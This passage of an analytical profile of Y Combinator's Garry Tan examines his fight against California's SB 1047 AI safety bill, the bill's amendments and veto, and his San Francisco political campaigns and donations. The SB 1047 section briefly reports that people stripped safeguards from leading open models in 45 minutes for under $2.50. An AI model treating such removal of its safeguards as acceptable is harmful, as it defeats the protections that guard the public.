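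Tan and a16z present this as a fight for "Little Tech", their name for startups as a political interest separate from the largest technology companies. In their view, regulation protects big companies because they can afford the lawyers that a new rule requires and startups cannot. Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". Wiener told Tech Brew (2024) that Google and Meta also opposed it, which they would be unlikely to do if it favoured them. Their opposition doesn't settle the matter, because a big company may dislike a law that hurts its smaller rivals more. But the Little Tech argument is strong only if startups have to comply with the bill.

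Tan was more dismissive in his own posts. Fortune (2024) quoted one that read "EA just doing EA things". EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into preventing AI disasters. In the post, Tan commented on the bill's supporters without giving an argument against the bill. Those supporters also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. None of the five most-watched videos on Tan's channel deals with the bill.

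### Could developers go to jail?

YC wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath. An honest mistake about what a model might do is not perjury. Only the officer who signed the certificate could commit perjury, so ordinary programmers were not at risk.

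The better objection is that the officer had to swear to things nobody could know. Ng points out in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, though even leading researchers disagree about those harms. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates much less informative.

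Both are good reasons to think the certificate was badly designed, but neither supports YC's claim, which frightened founders with a threat that was not in the bill. An officer would be lying if they certified that a model could not help design a weapon after seeing it help testers do so, but not if they wrote "we do not know." The think tank Brookings reached a similar conclusion about YC's claim in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, although some critics feared that an ambitious one might use the clause against a company.

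### Did the bill cover startups?

The $100 million floor on the cost of training a single model excluded almost all YC startups. Tan has said that the median YC startup raises about $2.2 million around Demo Day, and the floor was about 45 times that amount. The Frontier Model Division could change the computing threshold, but only the Legislature could change the floor, apart from adjustments for inflation.

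Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless argued that the bill would soon reach many startups. It made four points, of which only the last two hold up:

- Computing power was growing so fast that three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that number applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and these models had used the operations for their original training. Cheaper computing would also help startups, because a company that spent $20 million on a model would stay outside the law however many operations the money bought.
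- Anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. This misreads the bill, which placed the duties on whoever did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. A startup that connected a covered model to its own software was not a developer.
- Some AI startups had raised well over $100 million to train models. This is true, and the bill could have covered them, but they are rare and can afford lawyers.
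- Fine-tuning had no minimum cost. This was a real gap. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and the sum would fall as computing became cheaper.

Wiener therefore overstated his case when he wrote that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, although he mentioned fine-tuning elsewhere in the same letter. Startups could also suffer indirectly, because if a court ordered a developer to shut down a model, every company with a product built on it would lose access. That is a better argument for Little Tech than the claim that startups would have to comply, but such a shutdown would come only after a serious failure by the developer.

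### Were open models at risk?

Developers of open models publish the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and change them. The developers cannot switch off those copies afterwards. YC feared that a shutdown rule would make such releases illegal.

Wiener replied that the rule applied only to models within the developer's control. He intended that, but the June wording was unclear. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The control condition followed only the third item, so Andreessen Horowitz could reasonably read the second as including published models. Brookings also found the wording ambiguous.

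The larger problem, which fixing that phrase would not have solved, was that developers were responsible for what other people did with their open models. The original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could meet this duty. It noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after about 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) of fine-tuning. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A stranger could therefore cheaply make a safe model dangerous. Brookings reports that people removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

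YC was right to worry about the largest open models, and Wiener's letter doesn't adequately address that concern. "De facto ban" still goes too far, because smaller open models were exempt and developers could release even a covered model if its risks were reasonable. The same problem is also the best argument for the bill, because if anyone can remove a model's safeguards for a few dollars, the developer's last chance to prevent a catastrophe is before publishing it.

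### Would companies leave California?

YC wrote that companies outside California would be free of the burden, which would create "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so moving its headquarters to Texas would not exempt it.

Those words are not in the bill. Andreessen Horowitz noted that no clause made doing business in the state or dealing with Californians a condition of coverage. It argued that a company could therefore avoid the law by moving, since courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. But the bill was not limited to Californian companies. A court might well have applied it to a company that sold a covered model to people in California, and the Legislature could have settled the question with one sentence. The text neither guaranteed an exemption for companies that moved, as YC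 assumed, nor ruled one out, as Wiener suggested.

A company was more likely to withhold a model from California than to leave. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from the San Francisco Bay Area, raised the possibility of withholding in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, citing Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. Meta's decision shows that the risk was real, though California would be a hard market for an AI company to give up. Wiener recalled that people had also expected Miami and Austin to replace San Francisco as the centre of the technology industry.

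### The amendments and the veto

Wiener accepted several of the critics' points in August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main changes, and the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), includes others.

| | June 2024 | Final text |
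|---|---|---|
| False statements about compliance | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", a familiar legal test |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | More than $10 million |
| Shutdown | Unclear for published models | Only models the developer controls |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves thresholds set by an existing agency |
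| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |

The amendments removed the basis for YC's claim about jail and closed the gap on fine-tuning. Brookings considers it more important that lawmakers, at the request of the AI company Anthropic, stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before a critical harm was at least imminent. The final text is less clear, because it ties the large penalties to actual or imminent harm but lists court orders without that condition.

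Some critics still opposed the bill. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in the newsletter From the New World, welcomed the end of criminal liability but complained that the bill still punished AI research instead of "bad actors". Tan also remained opposed, and later wrote that SB 1047 would have "chilled AI development across the state".

The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule based on model size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, an objection close to Ng's argument about motors. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only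 law might well be justified.

Newsom's veto gave Tan the result he wanted, but the reason for it should worry him. Newsom objected to the bill's threshold, which YC had also called arbitrary. A law that addressed his objection would have to cover smaller models, which startups are much more likely to build. Little Tech may be better off with a crude rule that exempts everyone below $100 million than with a more precise one.

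### Tan's position since the veto

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and that Wiener followed its work with a milder bill, SB 53. In July 2025 the committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to protect smaller startups. It also required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, not to be able to do so. These changes addressed two of YC's complaints, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

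In 2026 Tan and Wiener became allies and announced SB 1074, the BASED Act, at YC's headquarters. Tan explains in *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech* that the bill would stop the largest technology companies from favouring their own products in search results, using private data to copy sellers, and making marketplace access depend on buying other services. It would apply to companies worth more than $1 trillion with at least 100 million monthly US users, which he lists as Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. One of his examples is Replit, a tool for building apps with AI, which fell from first to third place in Apple's chart of free developer tools after Apple blocked its updates.

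Tan says his two positions are consistent because "both fights protect founders from structural disadvantage". In 2024 the threat came from regulators, and now it comes from companies that control access to customers. He still opposes breaking up those companies, because they buy startups, and YC earns money when they do.

His explanation makes sense as a defence of founders, but it weakens some of YC's arguments against SB 1047. The BASED Act also uses size thresholds, and it would let consumers, businesses and the attorney general sue, whereas Wiener had let only the attorney general enforce SB 1047. Tan evidently accepts thresholds, lawsuits and state regulation when they apply to large companies. SB 1047 was aimed at large companies too, so his case against it depends on indirect harm to startups, especially through open models.

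He does not discuss SB 53 or the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models, in the article. But he writes of the BASED Act, "DC couldn't get this done. California can." It would be hard for him to then argue on principle that states should leave technology regulation to Washington.

Tan has also said little in his advice to founders about the dangers SB 1047 was meant to prevent. His reverse Pascal's wager, which leaves superhuman AI out of the business plan, is reasonable for founders because they can do little about superhuman AI. A legislature can do more, and a biological attack planned with the help of AI could happen long before AI surpasses people at everything.

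## San Francisco politics

Tan had been donating to San Francisco political causes for nine years when he opposed SB 1047. Nearly all of the city's elected officials are Democrats, so the main contest is between the party's progressives and its moderates, who generally want more police and fewer restrictions on building. Tan calls himself a moderate Democrat, and his usual opponents are the progressives on the Board of Supervisors, the city's eleven-member legislature.

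### What he wants for the city

Housing was Tan's first political issue. In 2015 he began donating to YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") groups, which campaign for more homebuilding. He told the San Francisco Business Times in 2020 that he supported every kind of housing, including subsidised homes and homeless shelters. According to *Garry Tan 3.0*, Firstenberg's report for a group that opposes tech money in local politics, he became much more active during the Covid-19 pandemic and dates his political awakening to the attacks on elderly Asian Americans in that period. Tan thinks progressive officials treated violent offenders too leniently. He also wants more money for police to deal with property crime, and public schools that reward merit and achievement.

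In a post on X on 1 January 2025, Tan called the result he hopes for a "boom loop". It is the reverse of the "doom loop" many people feared after the pandemic, in which empty offices would cut the city's tax revenue, services would get worse, and more people and companies would leave. In a boom loop, safety attracts residents and businesses, and their growth pays for better services. This depends heavily on housing, because a boom that adds well-paid workers faster than homes raises rents and pushes other people out. He recognised this in the post and asked for enough homes for "every income level, tech or not".

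### The robotaxi video

Tan makes these arguments mostly on X and rarely on his channel. The clearest exception is a 12-minute video about self-driving taxis from July 2023, which the local news site SFist (2023) described in detail. State regulators were about to decide whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Tan said some San Francisco politicians hated technology so much that they were making up statistics to justify a ban. He named six supervisors, told them "Your days are numbered!" and invited viewers to join GrowSF, a group that campaigns for moderates.

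Tan had some reason to complain about the statistics. The regulators had called the local transportation authority's methods "problematic", and in three of the four Waymo collisions that officials cited, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. But using a flawed method is not the same as lying, and the city also had concerns besides collisions. The Fire Department had counted 44 incidents that year in which robotaxis entered fire scenes, ran over hoses or blocked fire engines.

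Gil Duran's New Republic article *The Tech Plutocrats Dreaming of a Right-Wing San Francisco* notes that a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet that October. Cruise lost its permit and faced a fine for allegedly hiding key facts from regulators. The crash supported the city's caution about Cruise but is much weaker evidence for caution about Waymo. Tan did not disclose in the video that YC had invested in Cruise. YC told SFist that it no longer owned any of the company, but it still had stakes in other self-driving businesses.

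*Into the Garryverse*, a 2026 Gazetteer SF profile, lists criminal justice, schools and housing among Tan's subjects on X and on his YouTube channel, which it describes as "now-dormant".

### The recalls and GrowSF

Tan's first major victories came in 2022, when voters recalled three school board members and Chesa Boudin, the progressive district attorney. Tan gave $20,000 to the school board campaign and raised more from friends. He also gave at least $100,000 to the campaign against Boudin, whom he accused of failing to protect the public from violent criminals. He then supported Boudin's appointed successor, Brooke Jenkins, when she ran for election.

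GrowSF, which backed both recalls, publishes voter guides and advertisements. According to Axios' *GrowSF counts its "common sense" midterm successes* (2022), the group's founders had worked at Lyft and Google, and its top donors included Tan and Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Tan served on GrowSF's board until January 2025.

Reported totals for Tan's political donations differ. *Garry Tan gave almost $200K to local campaigns*, published by 48 Hills in early 2024, relied on a progressive group's list of $190,500 in donations since 2015. That list covers gifts to local candidates and causes, so it may leave out some of his money for political groups. Heather Knight's profile of Tan in the New York Times that March put the total at about $400,000. By February 2026, the local news site Mission Local put it at nearly $500,000.

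### The "die slow" post

Early on 27 January 2024, Tan posted on X an adaptation of a Tupac Shakur song attacking rival rappers. He replaced the rappers' names with those of seven supervisors and ended with a wish that they "die slow". When another user suggested he was drunk, he agreed. He deleted the post and apologised the next day, saying there was "no place, no excuse and no reason" for such language.

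In *One of San Francisco’s top tech millionaires is so angry about crime*, Ivanova (2024) reports that five of the supervisors then received letters at home with the words "Garry Tan is right!" and a wish that they and their loved ones would die slowly and painfully. Several went to the police. Democratic socialist supervisor Dean Preston accused Tan of encouraging political violence. The Harvey Milk LGBTQ Democratic Club asked candidates to return Tan's donations and called on him to leave GrowSF's board. The club's members had particular reason to take the post seriously because it is named after a supervisor who was assassinated in 1978, along with the mayor.

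Tan's spokesman, Sam Singer, called the post "a terrible, terrible mistake in quoting rap lyrics". The wording came from a song, but Tan chose the names himself, and they belonged to officials he was trying to remove from office. He did not ask anyone to threaten the officials, and whoever wrote the letters is responsible for them. But the letters named him, so the post evidently encouraged someone. Literary Hub reports that Tan soon went back to posting about as angrily as before, but without talking about death.

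Tan has also blocked tens of thousands of accounts on X, including journalists who had never interacted with him. SFist (2024) suggested that many San Franciscans might have missed the post because he had blocked them. Some of the people he has blocked know the city well and cannot reply when he gets something wrong, although anyone may block strangers and prominent people receive a lot of abuse.

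### Whose interests does he serve?

Duran argues in The New Republic that "moderate" is a misleading name for this politics. He writes that more police funding, jail for homeless drug users and wider video surveillance would fit a Republican platform, and he thinks the movement's real aim is rule by the wealthy. Part of his evidence is a talk Tan gave at the 2023 Network State Conference. The network state is the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea that online communities can build their own institutions and eventually become countries. Tan told the audience that Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter had given them "parallel media". He also wanted parallel schools, nonprofits and unions to replace "the unelected parts of the system".

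The Phoenix Project, which published Firstenberg's report, quotes a more extreme line from a video it says Tan uploaded to YouTube. In the video, he said that building a network state in San Francisco would let its supporters take over "every nation in the world".

Tan's talk shows that he wants much more than a few seats on the board, but not that he wants to end democracy, since anyone may start a newspaper or a school. Duran is less convincing when he relies on Tan's associates, such as Musk and Peter Thiel, because people who agree about crime can disagree about much else. Tan's support for subsidised housing and shelters also fits poorly with the Republican label.

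YC's political donations better fit the charge that Tan serves the wealthy. Firstenberg reports that YC's Little Tech PAC, a fund for campaign donations, spent $117,000 in its first six months, mostly on conservative candidates, including the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz. Companies often give to whichever party is in power, so these donations may reflect YC's business interests more than Tan's beliefs, but that explanation does little to rebut the charge.

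Tan says that progressive policies hurt ordinary residents, and that Californians need to understand how much their economy depends on investment and entrepreneurship. Singer told Ivanova that progressive policies had led to more violent crime, burglaries and car thefts. Singer also said that neighbourhood leaders were driving the campaign and that the technology industry was only backing it.

### Garry's List

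When Tan left GrowSF's board in January 2025, he said he would spend more time on startups and AI, and in Washington. Firstenberg links the decision to the defeat of three of the movement's candidates for supervisor in November 2024, and says Tan then lobbied the Trump administration for tax breaks for startups. In February 2026 he returned to California politics with his own organisation, Garry's List.

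Garry's List (2026) describes itself as an invitation-only community for "radical centrists", who must use their real names. Tan complained that every recall campaign in San Francisco had started from scratch, and he wanted something permanent that could work across the state. His co-founders are Shaudi Fulp, a Sacramento lobbyist, and Forrest Liu, an activist against anti-Asian violence. Mission Local reports that Liu once challenged Connie Chan, one of the seven supervisors in the "die slow" post, to a fistfight. Liu was an odd choice of co-founder because Tan had apologised to Chan two years earlier.

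Garry's List is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it can spend money on elections without naming all its donors, as long as less than half its spending goes to elections. Tan built the group's website with Claude Code, and it publishes more than a dozen articles a month under his name. Gazetteer SF ran excerpts from five of these articles through three AI detectors, and the results showed a high likelihood that AI had written much of the text. Such detectors make mistakes, but Singer acknowledged that the group uses AI to make sense of public records and said its team reviews everything.

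In the June 2026 election, Tan's group, Garry's List, opposed Proposition D, San Francisco's "Overpaid CEO" tax measure. Tan gave $76,000 to the opposition, the group's PAC sponsored efforts against the measure, and a related venture, Garry's Studios, made an AI-generated advertisement. Tickets to Tan's public interview with Governor Newsom that month cost $50 each and raised money for the PAC.

The group's main target in November was Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires to pay for healthcare. Garry's List published at least 20 articles against it, including "California's Wealth Tax Will Murder the Next Apple", which predicted that startups would leave in large numbers. Few founders would have owed the tax. Tan estimates that a founder may still own 10 to 30% of a company when it is sold. For that stake to be worth $1 billion, the company must be worth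 at least $3.3 billion if the founder owns 30%, or $10 billion if the founder owns 10%. The tax might still have discouraged the most ambitious founders, especially if they expected the state to repeat it.

A common objection to taxing wealth is that founders hold theirs in shares, not cash. Jacobin's *Billionaires Always Want to Maintain Control* (2026) argues that a deal Mark Zuckerberg made with Meta before the vote shows how billionaires can turn shares into cash, and that they care even more about keeping control of their companies. Tan is reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so he probably would not have owed the tax. But some of YC's most successful founders would have, and he has good business reasons to keep them in California.

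### How much difference has he made?

Tan has been on the winning side in most of his big campaigns:

| Campaign | Tan's part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| School board recall, 2022 | $20,000 | Voters removed three members |
| Boudin recall, 2022 | At least $100,000 | Voters removed Boudin |
| "Dump Dean", 2024 | $50,000 | Preston lost, 47% to 53% |
| Against Proposition D, June 2026 | $76,000 | The measure failed |
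| Matt Mahan for governor, June 2026 | $40,000 | Mahan did not reach the final round |
| Against Proposition 40, November 2026 | At least 20 articles | The measure failed, 46.8% to 53.2% |

Tan's money probably mattered most against Preston, who lost to Bilal Mahmood by about a thousand votes, according to Gazetteer SF. But other technology investors and political groups also backed Mahmood, who credited his own detailed policies for the win. GrowSF's side has a one-vote majority on the Board of Supervisors, according to its voter guide, *November 3, 2026 General Election* (2026). It probably would not have that majority if Preston had kept his seat.

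Tan's donations are small for these elections. Candidates and committees had raised more than $27 million for the 2024 city election by that August (Mission Local, 2024), and his $50,000 was about 0.2% of that. Larsen gave $540,000 to committees supporting or opposing candidates in the November 2026 election (San Francisco Ethics Commission, *November 03, 2026 Election*, 2026), more than Tan had given in the decade to February 2026.

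Even large campaign spending often fails. In 2024, TogetherSF, a group backed by the investor Michael Moritz, promoted a ballot measure with $9.5 million behind it, which lost to a rival measure with about $117,000. Mission Local reports that labour unions spent more than $1.1 million in Chan's district in the same election, and she kept her seat. In June 2026 she advanced to the final round of a race for Congress against Scott Wiener, according to the San Francisco Bay Times' *Election Results for the 2026 California Primary* (2026).

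The 2026 victories also had more important causes than Tan. Daniel Lurie, the popular moderate mayor, led the public campaign against Proposition D, and KQED's *Daniel Lurie's Endorsements Are Dominating San Francisco's Early Returns* (2026) treats that month's results as a sign of his political strength. *California's Billionaires Spent $333 Million to Kill a One-Time 5 Percent Tax* (Armitage, 2026) reports that about 80 billionaires paid for the main committee opposing Proposition 40. Singer had reported that Garry's List held $220,221 in cash, about 1/1,500 of what the billionaires spent.

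Tan's organising, online audience and position at YC may give him more influence than his donations do, though their effect is much harder to measure. After the recalls, he hosted a gathering of the leaders of GrowSF, TogetherSF and Neighbors for a Better San Francisco. He has about a million followers on X, and founders and investors have good reason to stay friendly with the head of YC.

Tan says his side turned San Francisco around. Reported crime fell sharply in 2024 and 2025, but it also fell in most large American cities, so local politics can explain only part of the improvement. Duran similarly points out that the city had more crime under earlier moderate leaders, but so did the country as a whole. The same caution applies to blaming Boudin for crime during the pandemic. Tan's side can point to much less progress on housing. Builders completed few homes in 2024 and 2025, partly because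 interest rates and construction costs were high, and rents rose in 2025 as the AI industry grew.
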